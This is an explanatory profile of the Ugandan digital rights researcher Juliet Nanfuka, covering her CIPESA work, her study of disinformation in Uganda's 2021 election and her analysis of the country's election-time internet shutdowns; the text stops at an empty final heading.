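# Juliet Nanfuka: career and published work on digital rights, disinformation and AI in Africa

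## Who is Juliet Nanfuka, and how did she come to work on digital rights?

Juliet Nanfuka is a researcher and writer who works on digital rights in Africa. She is Research and Communications Officer at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), an information and communication technology (ICT) policy organisation in Kampala, Uganda, according to its staff page in September 2026. She trained as a journalist, and much of her published work is short articles on CIPESA's website. She has also written a report on Uganda's tax on social media, a paper on internet access in Africa and a book chapter on disinformation in Uganda's 2021 election.

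Digital rights are human rights, such as free expression, privacy and access to information, as they apply online. According to a conference programme on CIPESA's website, some people also use the term for a way of evaluating technologies and policies, or for collective action against injustices that technology brings. Nanfuka mostly means the first. In a typical article, she asks whether a new law or government order removes an online freedom that people already have on paper.

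### From journalism to CIPESA

Nanfuka earned a bachelor's degree in journalism at Rhodes University in South Africa, specialising in writing and digital media. She then worked in communications strategy, publicity, branding and market research across East and Southern Africa, according to a biography that CIPESA published in September 2016. It also mentions her advocacy for access to medication and for rights online. The medication work probably came first, because the Amani Institute's alumni profile, *Juliet N. Nanfuka*, describes her work for CIPESA as the more recent part of her human rights career. None of her biographies names an earlier employer, dates the degree or gives the year she joined CIPESA.

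Her bylines show that by the second half of 2014 she was writing for CIPESA about ICT4Democracy in East Africa, a network of seven organisations in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda that used phones, radio and social media to involve citizens in government. One member ran a toll-free line in northern Uganda for complaints about health services. Tanzania's human rights commission encouraged people to report abuses by phone. CIPESA coordinated the network, and two Swedish aid bodies funded it.

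Around the same time, Nanfuka wrote *Understanding Information Flows in the Education Sector in Mayuge, Uganda*, a summary of a partner organisation's study of how news about schools travelled in one rural district. Parents and teachers relied mainly on radio, while the district education office mainly sent text messages. Some residents, including local leaders, did not know where to find information on education. Nanfuka portrayed the government as inefficient rather than hostile, and advised officials to use the channels that parents and teachers already used.

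In early 2015, Nanfuka reported on two CIPESA surveys about Uganda's Access to Information Act of 2005. CIPESA questioned 62 public officers from more than 30 government bodies and 235 citizens in ten districts. Only 18% of the officials and 10% of the citizens rated themselves extremely knowledgeable about the law. Just 39% of the officials had ever received a formal request under it, and 87% of requests were made informally, without mentioning the Act. The 10% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole, because the citizens surveyed were mainly university students, journalists and staff of civil society organisations, who are more likely than most Ugandans to know about such a law.

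Her writing from 2015 deals far more with restrictions on speech. She objected that Kenya's Security Laws (Amendment) Act of 2014 widened the intelligence service's surveillance powers without adequate procedural safeguards. She also collected cases of Kenyans in trouble over their online posts. A court jailed a student for Facebook comments about the president. Police arrested a journalist who had tweeted about corruption in a county government, and prosecutors charged him with "misuse of a licensed communication platform to cause anxiety". She acknowledged the government's reason for the law, a series of attacks by the militant group al-Shabaab, and noted that some Kenyans thought hate speech charges were justified after the election violence of 2007 and 2008. In another article that year, on CIPESA's website, she asked Tanzania to protect citizens' rights in its Cybercrime Bill.

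Nanfuka probably made this turn more because CIPESA's subject was becoming more contentious than because her own convictions changed. She was a communications specialist there, and the organisation already ran a project called OpenNet Africa that monitored internet freedom. Kenya and Tanzania had also both brought forward new laws within a few months.

Nanfuka was already in the field, working with CIPESA, when she joined the Kenyan cohort of the Amani Institute's 2016 postgraduate certificate in social innovation management. That October she went to Durban for an exchange on gender and internet governance between Ugandan and South African participants. *Participant Bios for the Uganda/South Africa Gender and internet Governance Exchange (gigX)* (2016), from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network, mentions her interest in links between online rights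 and social innovation. Another participant was the Ugandan blogger Prudence Nyamishana, whom Nanfuka later interviewed about the social media tax.

### The leadership programme and the social media tax

Nanfuka was one of six people selected for the first cohort of the Open Internet for Democracy Leaders Program, which three American organisations ran jointly. One of the three, the National Democratic Institute (NDI), announced the selection in *Six Open Internet Advocates Selected for First Cohort of Global Open Internet*. The other five participants came from Tunisia, Paraguay, Cameroon, the Philippines and Pakistan. Each participant was to carry out an advocacy project in their own country, write for the programme's website and help draft a handbook for other campaigners. Nanfuka's biographies list no fellowship, and this programme is the closest equivalent.

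The Center for International Private Enterprise (CIPE), another of the organisers, said the competition drew 186 candidates from 66 countries. In July 2018 the six travelled to Washington, where they met members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and spoke on a panel before about 150 people. CIPE quoted Nanfuka as saying that bloggers in Ethiopia had faced arrest, and their relatives assault, "simply for publishing a story".

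Uganda's tax had come into force that same month. People had to pay 200 Ugandan shillings a day, about five US cents, to use WhatsApp, Facebook, Twitter and similar services. President Yoweri Museveni argued that the charge would help the country cope with *olugambo*, or gossip. In May 2019 Nanfuka (2019) announced a report on the tax. She had written it for the third organiser, the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), as part of the leaders' initiative.

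Writing for CIMA, Nanfuka examined what the tax had done to the news, while most critics had asked what it would do to political speech. The Uganda Communications Commission, the national regulator, reported that internet penetration fell from 47% to 35% in the first three months, yet the news websites she examined had hardly suffered. The damage she found was less direct. Journalists told her that readers reacted less to their posts and that it took longer to find and check stories through social media.

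The evidence for these findings is uneven. Nanfuka could compare circulation figures for the *Daily Monitor*, a private newspaper, which were 17,608 copies between July and September 2018 and 17,436 in the previous period. For websites, she relied mainly on what editors told her. She also had rankings from May 2019, which showed where visitors came from but included no figures from before the tax. The fall in internet penetration is also hard to interpret. Nanfuka suggested that it could be due to virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users avoid the tax by connecting through another country. But people using a VPN are still online, so this explanation works only if the regulator's count missed them.

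She also quoted a supporter of the tax, Timothy Kalyegira, a veteran journalist whom the authorities had arrested in 2011 over his critical writing. He called it "the right idea, right concept but the wrong government". Nanfuka herself considered the tax a step in the wrong direction. She noted that it came while the state was pursuing Robert Kyagulanyi, a musician and opposition leader who relied on Facebook to reach supporters. That evidence is circumstantial, and she attributed the suspicion about the timing to "many onlookers".

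### CIPESA, its forum and its yearly report

CIPESA is a non-governmental organisation that tries to influence decisions about technology in support of good governance, human rights and livelihoods, according to Media Rights Agenda's *CIPESA to Hold 2026 Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa in Mauritius*. It does research, trains people and lobbies governments. For example, CIPESA told APC that in a project that began in 2015, it reviewed Uganda's internet policies, published briefs, held a public discussion of the country's draft data protection law and taught digital safety to 27 journalists.

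CIPESA's staff page lists twenty people, including lawyers, a technologist and several former journalists. The executive director, Wairagala Wakabi, has worked there since 2006 and also studied at Rhodes. By 2025 CIPESA had shifted much of its attention to artificial intelligence and digital public infrastructure, which includes national digital identity systems and online government services. In the notice for its 2025 annual report, CIPESA wrote that governments across Africa were rapidly expanding both AI and digital public infrastructure.

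CIPESA's main public event is the Forum on Internet Freedom in Africa (FIFAfrica), a yearly conference which it launched in 2014. CIPESA says the forum brings together officials, campaigners, companies and researchers to discuss subjects from free expression to cryptocurrency. In 2015 it was still called the Forum on Internet Freedom in East Africa, and Nanfuka wrote the account of it on CIPESA's site. When CIPESA later took the event to Addis Ababa, it wrote that the forum had spent its first years in Kampala, then moved to Johannesburg in 2017 and Accra in 2018, both times with a partner organisation.

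The thirteenth edition ran in Balaclava, Mauritius, from 28 September to 1 October 2026, the dates announced in CIPESA's *Mauritius Set to Host Africa's Leading Internet Freedom Forum*. The programme included artificial intelligence, data governance, platform accountability and digital security, according to CIPESA's *Promoting Effective and Inclusive ICT Policy in Africa* (2026). CIPESA's *Building Policies and Practices That Enable Responsible AI Use in Civil Society* describes one workshop where CIPESA and the Thomson Reuters Foundation took civil society groups through the legal risks of AI.

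CIPESA uses the forum to launch its yearly State of Internet Freedom in Africa report, which studies law and practice in several countries. The eleventh edition, in 2024, covered technology and elections in a year when at least 20 African countries had votes scheduled, according to the Press Council's *Digital authoritarianism a growing concern*. The 2025 edition covers AI and digital democracy in 14 countries, and CIPESA scheduled the 2026 edition for launch in Mauritius. Nanfuka wrote *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications*, an article on CIPESA's website that presents the organisation's findings from the 2025 study.

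The same caution applies to much of what she signs, because part of her job is to write about CIPESA's activities. The website African Liberty describes her duties as producing content on online rights, analysing ICT policy, dealing with the media and building relationships with other advocates. One of her articles reports on an October 2025 workshop that taught 20 journalists from Eastern Africa to cover digital public infrastructure. It appears on the same page as CIPESA's *Safeguarding African Democracies Against AI-Driven Disinformation*. *How CIPESA Is Supporting Harmonised Data Governance in African Countries*, also by Nanfuka, covers a year of work with the African Union and a German development programme to advise governments. Her own opinions are easier to find in her commentary on laws, taxes and internet shutdowns.

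### Affiliations outside CIPESA

The contributor's note to Nanfuka's 2024 book chapter has the fullest list of her outside connections. It describes her as a contributing writer for the African Digital Rights Network and a member of a working group on information for development in UNESCO's Information for All Programme. It also mentions that she has written for CIMA and the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), an economics research organisation.

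Of these, the African Digital Rights Network matters most to her research. It brings together activists, analysts and academics who study digital rights across the continent. *Digital Disinformation in Africa* (Roberts and Karekwaivanane, 2024) lists the network's size as more than forty people from fifteen African countries in its acknowledgements and more than fifty people in its introduction. The book's editors wanted to correct a literature that had looked mostly at Europe and North America, and most of the authors they recruited were nationals of the countries they wrote about. Nanfuka wrote about Uganda, and Simone Toussi, a colleague at CIPESA, wrote about Cameroon's 2018 presidential election.

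Nanfuka has written for INET and CIMA but held no post at either. INET's author page for her lists one paper, from March 2022, and her work for CIMA was the 2019 tax report. Her membership of the UNESCO group is a formal role, but it may have ended, since the latest evidence for it is the 2024 note and CIPESA's staff page does not mention the group.

### Main publications

- 2014: *ICT4Democracy in East Africa Network Activities Update*
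- 2015: *Using ICT to Promote the Right to Information*
- 2015: *Tanzania Cybercrime Bill Should Safeguard Citizens' Rights on the Internet*
- 2015: *Forum Sparks Debate on Internet Freedom in Africa*
- May 2016: *Uganda Again Blocks Social Media to Stifle Anti-Museveni Protests*
- May 2019: report for CIMA on Uganda's social media tax
- March 2022: *Digital Access and Economic Transformation in Africa*
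- 2024: *Disinformation in Uganda's 2021 elections*, a chapter in *Digital Disinformation in Africa*
- 2025: *2025 State of Internet Freedom In Africa Report Documents the Implications*
- 2025: *Strengthening Media Reporting on Digital Public Infrastructure in Eastern Africa*
- January 2026: *Uganda's Election and the Lingering Legacy of Internet Blockage*

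## What did she find about disinformation in Uganda's 2021 election?

Nanfuka found that supporters of both main candidates spread falsehoods before Uganda's election of 14 January 2021, and that the government's side was better organised and funded. President Museveni was seeking a sixth term against Robert Kyagulanyi, better known as Bobi Wine. Covid-19 rules limited rallies, so much of the campaign took place online.

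In "Disinformation in Uganda's 2021 elections", her chapter in *Digital Disinformation in Africa*, Nanfuka asked whose interests disinformation served. Her examples leave little doubt that both sides used it, but she did not measure how common it was or how many voters saw it.

### Disinformation as a tool of power

Nanfuka defined disinformation as the intentional spread of false information for political purposes. She followed the researchers Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan in separating it from misinformation, which is false information that people share without meaning harm, and mal-information, which is true information that people share to cause harm. On these definitions, whether a false photograph is disinformation or misinformation depends on the intent of the person who posts it.

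She then placed disinformation within digital authoritarianism, which means the use of digital technology to reduce citizens' freedoms and rights. From the political scientist Steven Feldstein she took six techniques of repression:

- surveillance
- censorship
- disinformation
- cyberattacks
- internet shutdowns
- arrests of, and violence against, people for what they do online

Nanfuka wrote that Uganda had seen all six in recent years. This approach is useful because it highlights powers that only the state has, such as ordering phone companies to block messages, as well as tactics open to anyone, such as posting a false photograph. In 2011, the state told phone companies to block texts containing words such as "dictator", "teargas" and "Ben Ali", the name of Tunisia's ousted president. When Facebook and Twitter went down later that year, the state denied involvement until a leaked letter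 showed that the regulator had ordered the block.

However, she sometimes stretched her definition of disinformation, which requires intent. She included the government's earlier claims that its critics were inciting violence, partly because the government never proved them in court. But officials could have believed those claims without being able to prove them.

Nanfuka reported that an estimated 5,000 bots (automated accounts) promoted Museveni on Twitter and derided his main opponent, Kizza Besigye, in the 2016 election. She took the number from a study by CIPESA (2016) and its partner Outbox. The study covered tweets about two presidential debates under a single hashtag, so the number is not an estimate for the whole campaign. Freedom House's internet freedom report, *Uganda*, also mentions pro-Museveni bots in 2016, but it relies on the same study and gives no number. Nanfuka acknowledged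 that nobody had established whether the American marketing firms working for the ruling party were involved with the bots.

### Two hashtags in November 2020

Nanfuka studied disinformation in the 2021 election through desk research and tweets. She used NodeXL, a program for analysing social networks, to collect tweets from 16 to 30 November 2020 under two rival hashtags. Government supporters used #StopHooliganism to portray protesters as violent, and opposition supporters used #StopPoliceBrutalityInUganda to condemn the police. Kyagulanyi was arrested on 18 November, and security forces killed 54 people in the protests that followed, by the police's own count. Nanfuka looked for the most influential accounts and for examples of false posts, and added cases from Facebook and YouTube.

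A high rank in her list of influential accounts did not mean that an account was spreading a hashtag's message. The accounts of the Uganda Police Force and Museveni were both in the top ten for #StopPoliceBrutalityInUganda because people kept mentioning them in complaints.

Nanfuka chose Twitter because politicians and journalists used it and because researchers could then collect tweets for free. But only about 1% of Ugandans were on it, so her sample is a poor guide to what most voters saw. CIPESA's larger study, *How Online Narratives Played Out on Twitter* (2021), found that media houses did pick up some of the misleading images from Twitter and pass them on to bigger audiences.

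CIPESA analysed about 2.2 million tweets from November 2020 to January 2021 and also found both camps using pictures out of context. The two hashtags rose together whenever police arrested a presidential candidate, especially Kyagulanyi. These findings make it less likely that Nanfuka happened to pick an unusual fortnight. The study is not a fully independent check, because CIPESA is her employer and used the same platform. It did not estimate what share of the tweets were false either.

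### The riot photograph and the false Obama tweet

One of Nanfuka's pro-government examples is a tweet with a photograph that supposedly showed "hooligans" destroying an expensive road. The photograph was from a riot in 2011. Her source was the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. In DFRLab's *Pro-government accounts use old images to depict Ugandan protesters as hooligans* (2020), the researcher Tessa Knight traced the photograph to an account called @k_siima, which had posted nothing between April and October 2020. The account tweeted it early on 4 November, and another pro-Museveni account then posted it 11 times. On 2 December @k_siima posted four more unrelated pictures as evidence of hooliganism. One still had a stock photo agency's watermark, and another showed a comedian whom police had arrested in 2018.

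All this is hard to explain as an honest mistake. But the tweet appeared twelve days before Nanfuka's sample began, so this example comes from DFRLab's research, not her own collection of tweets.

On the opposition side, she described a screenshot of a tweet in which Barack Obama appeared to support Kyagulanyi with the hashtag #FreeBobiWine. BBC's *Uganda election*, a fact-check published during the campaign, found no record of Obama posting it. The verified-account tick was the wrong colour, "iPhone" had a capital I, and the image looked as if it had been made with a free online tool for creating fake tweets.

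Nanfuka mistakenly wrote that people had retweeted it almost a million times. That number was part of the fake screenshot, and the BBC gave no figure for how far the image had spread.

The example also shows how hard it is to establish intent. Whoever made the screenshot presumably knew it was fake, but many of the people who shared it may have believed it. By Nanfuka's own definitions, those who believed it were spreading misinformation. She tended to show that a picture was false and then call it disinformation without asking what the poster knew. In another case, a Twitter user complaining about police brutality posted a picture from a 2017 protest in the Democratic Republic of Congo. That user could easily have been mistaken. The tweet, from 6 November, also falls outside her sample.

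Probably the most serious falsehood in the chapter was the state's defence of the shootings of November 2020, that the demonstrators had been violent. It did not depend on a doctored picture. Nanfuka cited a BBC Africa Eye investigation that found no evidence that any of seven people shot on Kampala Road had been rioting. She also acknowledged some real violence, including a crowd's beating of a policewoman.

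### Facebook removes a pro-government network

The best evidence of organisation also came from outside her sample. In DFRLab's *Social media disinformation campaign targets Ugandan presidential election* (2021), Knight described ten Twitter accounts that copied and pasted the same praise of Museveni. Eight of them quoted the same tweet by his press secretary, Don Wanyama, within about four minutes. DFRLab passed its early findings to Facebook, which then ran its own investigation.

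Facebook removed 220 accounts, 32 pages, 59 groups and 139 Instagram accounts. Facebook's *January 2021 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) linked them to the Government Citizens Interaction Center, part of Uganda's information technology ministry. Facebook counted about 512,000 accounts following some part of the network. Nanfuka dated the removals to 11 January and DFRLab to 8 January. The earlier date must be right, because Nanfuka cites a tweet from 9 January in which Wanyama complained about the removals.

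Facebook called the network "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for organised efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central. The rule is about who is posting, so a network can break it even with true posts, while an opposition supporter who shared the Obama screenshot from a genuine account would not have broken it. This helps explain why the removals fell almost entirely on one side, even though both sides were spreading falsehoods.

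Nanfuka noted that the platforms had not labelled any opposition activity in this way, and she thought the opposition's efforts were less structured. She was probably right, but the lack of a label is weak evidence. DFRLab found the network while studying disinformation and intimidation aimed at Kyagulanyi, so it was looking where it was most likely to find government supporters. Nanfuka cited no equally thorough search of opposition accounts.

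The network's link to the government is fairly strong. According to DFRLab's *Facebook removes inauthentic assets linked to Ugandan government* (2021), the government's media centre confirmed that some of the removed accounts belonged to its employees. One of those employees had shared a post asking why nobody had shot Kyagulanyi in the head when he took off his helmet. But DFRLab found no evidence that the two public relations firms in the network were working for the government. Nanfuka treated one of the firms, Robusto Communications, as having helped run the campaign, but she conceded that she could not establish who had planned it.

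Her evidence about money is weaker. She reported about $5,000 of advertising linked to the removed accounts, which is not much for a network with half a million followers. She also quoted an influencer who said someone paid for every tweet, but she did not say which side was paying. Her stronger point is that the ruling party, unlike the opposition, could draw on the state's budget and institutions.

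### The charge of foreign interference

Wanyama, who lost his own Facebook and Instagram accounts, said that foreign powers were trying to impose a puppet government on Uganda. He told AP that the removals were evidence of outside support for Kyagulanyi (*Uganda accuses Facebook of interfering in tense polls*, 2021). Museveni objected to a foreign company deciding "who is good [and] who is bad" in his country, the BBC's Dickens Olewe reported in *Uganda social media ban raises questions over regulation in Africa*.

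Part of this complaint is reasonable. An American company, acting on a tip from an American think tank, closed the accounts of ruling party supporters six days before a vote and promised a fuller explanation in February, after the election. Facebook also removed a page that appeared to belong to Cecilia Ogwal, an opposition member of parliament who had criticised police brutality, which suggests its methods were imprecise. Wanyama asked for independent oversight of the platforms, as have many of Facebook's critics elsewhere.

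There is much less evidence that Facebook was working for Kyagulanyi. Wanyama accused him of arranging the removals, but Knight told the BBC that she had not worked with him and that Facebook had reached its own conclusion. The government also tried to have its opponents removed from a foreign platform. In December 2020 the regulator asked Google to take down 17 YouTube channels that mostly supported Kyagulanyi, including his own. It said they were broadcasting without licences and that their reports had caused deadly riots. Google replied that it was very hard to remove a channel just because a government had asked.

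### Did the removals help the government?

Nanfuka argued that the platforms may have given the state a justification for repression by acting against only one side. The regulator ordered a block on social media on 12 January, and a full internet shutdown followed. A telecoms industry source told Reuters that officials had described the social media block as retaliation for Facebook's removals, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uganda bans social media ahead of critical vote*.

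The Kenyan researcher Odanga Madung, whom Nanfuka quoted, thought the removals had given Museveni an excuse for something he was going to do anyway. The government had blocked social media twice in 2016 without any comparable removals, so Facebook's action probably affected how the government explained its decision in 2021 more than the decision itself.

Nanfuka also suggested that one-sided removals could encourage harsher laws. She pointed to the Computer Misuse (Amendment) Act of 2022, which allows up to five years in prison for "misuse of social media". Police charged a blogger under it about two weeks after it took effect. But she offered no evidence that Facebook's decision had influenced the amendment, which came about twenty months after the removals. Uganda had already been prosecuting critics under the 2011 version of the law.

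Nanfuka recommended that platforms employ local staff who understand the languages and politics of the countries they moderate, but she did not argue that Facebook should have left the network alone. In one of her examples, some Facebook users noticed that the uniforms were wrong in a video of supposed Ugandan police violence, and a fact-checker later traced the footage to Zimbabwe. A moderator from Uganda might also have noticed the uniforms. But the government could put pressure on staff who live in the country, and Nanfuka did not discuss how platforms would protect them.

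She also called for laws and platform rules that protect people's rights online, for teaching people to judge what they read there, and for more research into who runs disinformation campaigns. The legal recommendation is the hardest to imagine in practice because it depends on a government that she accuses, in the same chapter, of using the law against its critics. Digital literacy and research depend less on the government, but neither would stop a falsehood from spreading in the last days before an election.

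### From election posts to AI and climate

Nanfuka discussed disinformation across Africa in a late 2023 article on CIPESA's website. She again described governments as key instigators, and said that opposition groups, activists and foreign agents sometimes played the same role. She was also concerned about laws against false news, and cited the case of Olamilekan Hammed, a Nigerian journalist whom the authorities held for more than 135 days after he republished a report about a governor's alleged criminal record.

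The 2023 article gives more attention to foreign involvement than the chapter does. Nanfuka mentioned Cambridge Analytica, a London company that worked to help Kenya's ruling party. She placed this work in a 2018 election, but Kenya voted in 2017. She could also draw on CIPESA's 2022 five-country study, *Disinformation Pathways and Effects*, which reported that governments and foreign actors, including Russia's Wagner Group, had used public relations firms, influencers and bots to manipulate opinion.

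The article mentions artificial intelligence only briefly. Nanfuka listed "more sinister tactics" that AI made possible among the obstacles to fighting disinformation, but gave no example. She also listed researchers' shrinking access to data from the platforms, which affects her own method because she had relied on free access to tweets for the 2021 chapter.

The AI problem was easier to see by Uganda's next election, in January 2026. Gore (2026) reported in *How AI-Driven Misinformation Threatens Uganda’s 2026 Elections* that altered images and manipulated videos had circulated early in the campaign, and that AI tools had changed how people made political content. Nanfuka took part in a study of that election by House of Seshat, a research institute, which analysed more than 1.1 million posts from TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and Facebook. Covering these platforms was much better than covering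 Twitter alone, since TikTok now accounts for nearly half of Uganda's internet traffic.

She told Musoke (2026), in *Memes, shutdowns and Museveni's seventh term*, that Grok, the AI assistant built into X, had written more than 2,000 posts in the weeks after the election, more than any human account in the country's political discussion. The number does not show how many of those posts were wrong, and it partly reflects how often Ugandans asked Grok questions, since Grok posts in reply to users. The researchers worried that people passed on AI-generated answers without checking them.

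In August 2026, Nanfuka announced her most recent project on the subject, a study of climate disinformation in Uganda and Ethiopia (*CIPESA and UNESCO Partner on Project to Strengthen Climate Change Information Integrity*, 2026). She mentioned misleading stories about deforestation, dams, droughts, landslides and oil and gas exploration. CIPESA planned to study how climate disinformation spreads, who drives it and what tactics they use, and to follow what African governments said before the United Nations climate conference in November 2026.

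Intent may be even harder to establish here than in the election. A fact-checker can trace an old photograph to a riot in 2011, but a claim about what a new dam will do to a river may be an honest prediction that turns out to be wrong. Governments and companies also have money at stake in dams and oil, so Nanfuka's question about whose interests a falsehood serves is still useful.

The research was meant to inform a fact-checking class at CIPESA's forum in Mauritius, online training for journalists and campaigners, and a public information campaign. The forum opened less than six weeks after the announcement, which left little time for new findings. CIPESA does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

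## What does she argue about internet shutdowns during elections?

Nanfuka argues that Uganda's government has cut off more of the internet at each election since 2016, and that this damages the credibility of the vote. She made this argument in an article days before the January 2021 election and in two more around the election of 15 January 2026. She is mostly convincing about the harm, but her account of escalation needs some qualification because the full shutdowns of 2021 and 2026 lasted about equally long.

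### From blocked apps to a blocked internet

Nanfuka (2021), in *Uganda's 2021 Election*, called that year's vote a "textbook case" of an election under authoritarian rule. She was writing after the government had blocked social media but before it cut off the whole internet. She traced the practice back to 2006, when the government blocked websites critical of President Museveni. She thought the social media block hurt the opposition most because so much of the campaign was online. Officials had already kept Kyagulanyi, the opposition candidate, off radio stations and stopped him from campaigning in most of the country.

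She also doubted that the regulator, the Uganda Communications Commission (UCC), had made the decision. Museveni said on television on 12 January 2021 that the block was retaliation for Facebook's removal of his supporters' accounts. Nanfuka concluded that the order came from the ruling party, and possibly from Museveni. Her conclusion seems fair, since he explained the motive himself.

To explain shutdowns more generally, she drew on CIPESA's research, which found that governments were more likely to disrupt the internet if they were less democratic or their leaders had been in power longer. Uganda fits both patterns. But these traits usually occur together, and neither explains why one election brings a harsher block than another.

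After the 2026 vote, Nanfuka (2026), in *Navigating The Aftermath of Uganda's Internet Shutdown*, described "a pattern of escalation" across three elections.

| Election | What the government blocked | When |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | Social media and mobile money | Four days around the vote; social media again in May, around Museveni's inauguration |
| January 2021 | App stores and social media, then the whole internet | Social media by 11 January; everything from 13 to 18 January, with the vote on 14 January |
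| January 2026 | Most public internet access, then social media | Most access from 13 to 17 January, with the vote on 15 January; social media for longer |

Her 2026 summary understates the 2016 restrictions, mentioning only the block on social media. Mobile money was also blocked, as her 2021 article and Freedom House both reported.

Uganda's 2021 and 2026 shutdowns also differed less than she implied. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which measures online censorship, found in *Uganda: Data on internet blocks and nationwide internet outage* (2021) that the 2021 blackout lasted four days. The 2026 blackout lasted four days and five hours, according to the Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026). A local contact told the Internet Society that the exemptions for critical services were new in 2026.

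The Berkman Klein Center's *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) quotes a better explanation from OONI's Maria Xynou. She thought the government was combining complete shutdowns with selective blocks to get the most political effect with the least economic and social harm. This accounts for both the exemptions and the social media block that outlasted the shutdown.

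### The 2026 shutdown, day by day

In the weeks before the vote, Aminah Zawedde, the top civil servant at the ICT ministry, and Nyombi Thembo, the head of the UCC, dismissed rumours of a shutdown as "false and misleading". Nanfuka reported in *Uganda's Election and the Lingering Legacy of Internet Blockage* that many people remained suspicious because of what had happened in 2016 and 2021.

One reason for suspicion was that Starlink, a satellite internet service that does not depend on local networks, switched off its service in Uganda on 1 January at the UCC's request. Nanfuka acknowledged that the company had no valid local licence, so the regulator had an ordinary legal reason to act. She also reported critics' view that the government was closing off a way around a future shutdown. Either way, Ugandans had one fewer alternative to local networks two weeks later.

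On 13 January the UCC ordered providers to cut off public internet access from 6 pm. Ugandans learned about the order from a leaked letter, according to Unwanted Witness (2026), a Ugandan digital rights group. Nanfuka's first article mentions the letter but still ends by urging the government to choose restraint "in the coming hours".

Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in *Uganda: Blanket Internet Shutdown Violates Rights* that the order covered web browsing, messaging, personal email and video streaming. It also stopped sales of new SIM cards and data roaming in some nearby countries. Hospitals, core banking systems, utilities, aviation and the Electoral Commission's secure portals were supposed to stay connected.

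When Ugandans voted on 15 January, some of the machines for checking voters' fingerprints and other biometric data failed. The government had spent at least 53.8 billion Ugandan shillings (about $15 million) on the machines. A spokesperson for the Electoral Commission acknowledged that some functions, including voter verification, needed the internet. Polling staff were to check voters by hand instead. Nanfuka discussed these failures alongside the shutdown but did not show that it had caused them. The commission's portals were exempt from the shutdown, so the failures may have had another cause.

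Partial access returned late on 17 January. Social media and messaging apps were still restricted on 19 January, when Nanfuka was writing her second article. OONI's tests found no significant problems with Instagram or X after 25 January, according to the Internet Society's *Internet services blocked in Uganda January 2026* (2026). Facebook, which the government banned in 2021, was still blocked in the middle of the year.

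### What the shutdown cost

Nanfuka wrote that market vendors, motorcycle taxi riders, freelancers and small traders lost business or had to go back to cash, which exposed them to theft and other dangers. In some cases, ride-hailing and delivery work stopped. People could not withdraw cash through mobile money, which millions of informal workers use. The Uganda Revenue Authority said the state lost income too, because the deadline for monthly tax returns fell on 15 January. Clearance costs for trucks at the border could not be paid as usual.

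The tax problems occurred even though, according to Human Rights Watch, the order exempted tax platforms, among other services. The Internet Society's local contact said many local services broke when they should have kept working. So a list of exemptions probably makes a shutdown look less harmful than it is.

Nanfuka gave no estimate of the total loss, and noted that financial companies were saying little about theirs. Two months later, CIPESA's *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda's Digital Economy* (2026) put the total loss at UGX 59.7 billion, or about $16 million. The estimate came from an online calculator, the Cost of Internet Shutdown Tool, and excluded the continuing restrictions on social media and mobile money. MTN and Airtel, the two largest providers, reportedly lost UGX 22.8 to 24 billion in data revenue.

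Other estimates are far higher. Unwanted Witness' *No Signal, No Voice* (2026) puts disrupted digital transactions at UGX 1.4 trillion. MTN's mobile money service alone handles about UGX 535 billion a day. The UGX 1.4 trillion total doesn't measure losses, however, because someone who cannot pay a bill on Thursday may pay it the next week.

*ISOC Uganda Calls for Uninterrupted Internet Access*, from the Internet Society Uganda Chapter, quoted a cost of about UGX 390 billion for the 2021 shutdown. This is more than six times CIPESA's figure for an earlier shutdown of similar length, though the economy had become more digital by 2021. The gap probably reflects different methods of calculation, so Nanfuka was wise to describe the damage without estimating a total.

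### Is a shutdown ever necessary or proportionate?

Under international human rights law, a government may restrict speech only if the restriction has a legal basis, is necessary for a legitimate aim, and is proportionate, meaning that its harm is not excessive compared with its benefit. Nanfuka wrote that shutdowns "raise questions" about necessity and proportionality. She clearly leans towards the view that they fail both tests, but she did not say so. CIPESA (2026) did call shutdowns disproportionate in its own statement.

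She opposes election shutdowns mainly because people need information most during an election. Voters use it to choose, and journalists and observers use it to check the count. Uganda's 2021 shutdown provides some direct evidence. CIO Africa's *How Uganda's internet shutdown affected election coverage* reports that Charity Ahimbisibwe, who led a Ugandan coalition of election observers, called it a huge impediment to the coalition's work. A government that wants people to trust the result has a strong reason to let them check it, though none of this proves that a shutdown changed a result.

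Nanfuka also argued that shutdowns affect people who are not online or do not own a suitable device. She did not explain how, but mobile money is the obvious example. CIPESA counted 36.3 million active mobile money accounts in Uganda in December 2025, compared with 18.5 million internet subscriptions. Although one person can have several accounts and several people can share a connection, the gap suggests that many Ugandans depend on digital payments without having their own internet access. A vendor without a smartphone also loses money when a shutdown prevents her customers from paying.

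### The government's case

The UCC said it acted on the advice of security agencies to limit misinformation, reduce the risk of electoral fraud and prevent incitement to violence. These risks were real, as both sides had spread falsehoods in 2021 and the protests of November 2020 had turned deadly. A false announcement of the winner could plausibly bring angry crowds onto the streets, and the UCC had warned the media that only the Electoral Commission could declare results.

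However, the government's record makes its explanation harder to accept. When Unwanted Witness sued over the 2021 shutdown, a UCC official told the court that the regulator had received credible reports of plans to organise violence online, and cited a letter of 13 January 2021 about a National Security Council decision. But social media had been blocked for about two days by then, and Museveni had already said the block was retaliation against Facebook. The letter could explain the full shutdown but not the earlier social media block.

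A shutdown also makes it harder to correct a rumour. Karen Allen, a consultant at the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) in Pretoria, collected evidence of this for ISS Today's *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*. One editor told her that the newsroom had struggled to verify reports of shootings and abductions, which led to exaggeration and hearsay. Reporters could confirm that police had gone to Kyagulanyi's home, but not the claim that he had been kidnapped. AI-generated footage of a helicopter above his house circulated despite the ban. Other editors could not use their websites or social media to tell voters what to do when the voting machines failed.

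This reporting, which is Allen's rather than Nanfuka's, is the best reply to the government's argument about misinformation. It shows that the shutdown silenced people who were trying to check rumours, while some false material still got through. It does not show that there would have been fewer rumours with the internet on.

### Denials and the missing state of emergency

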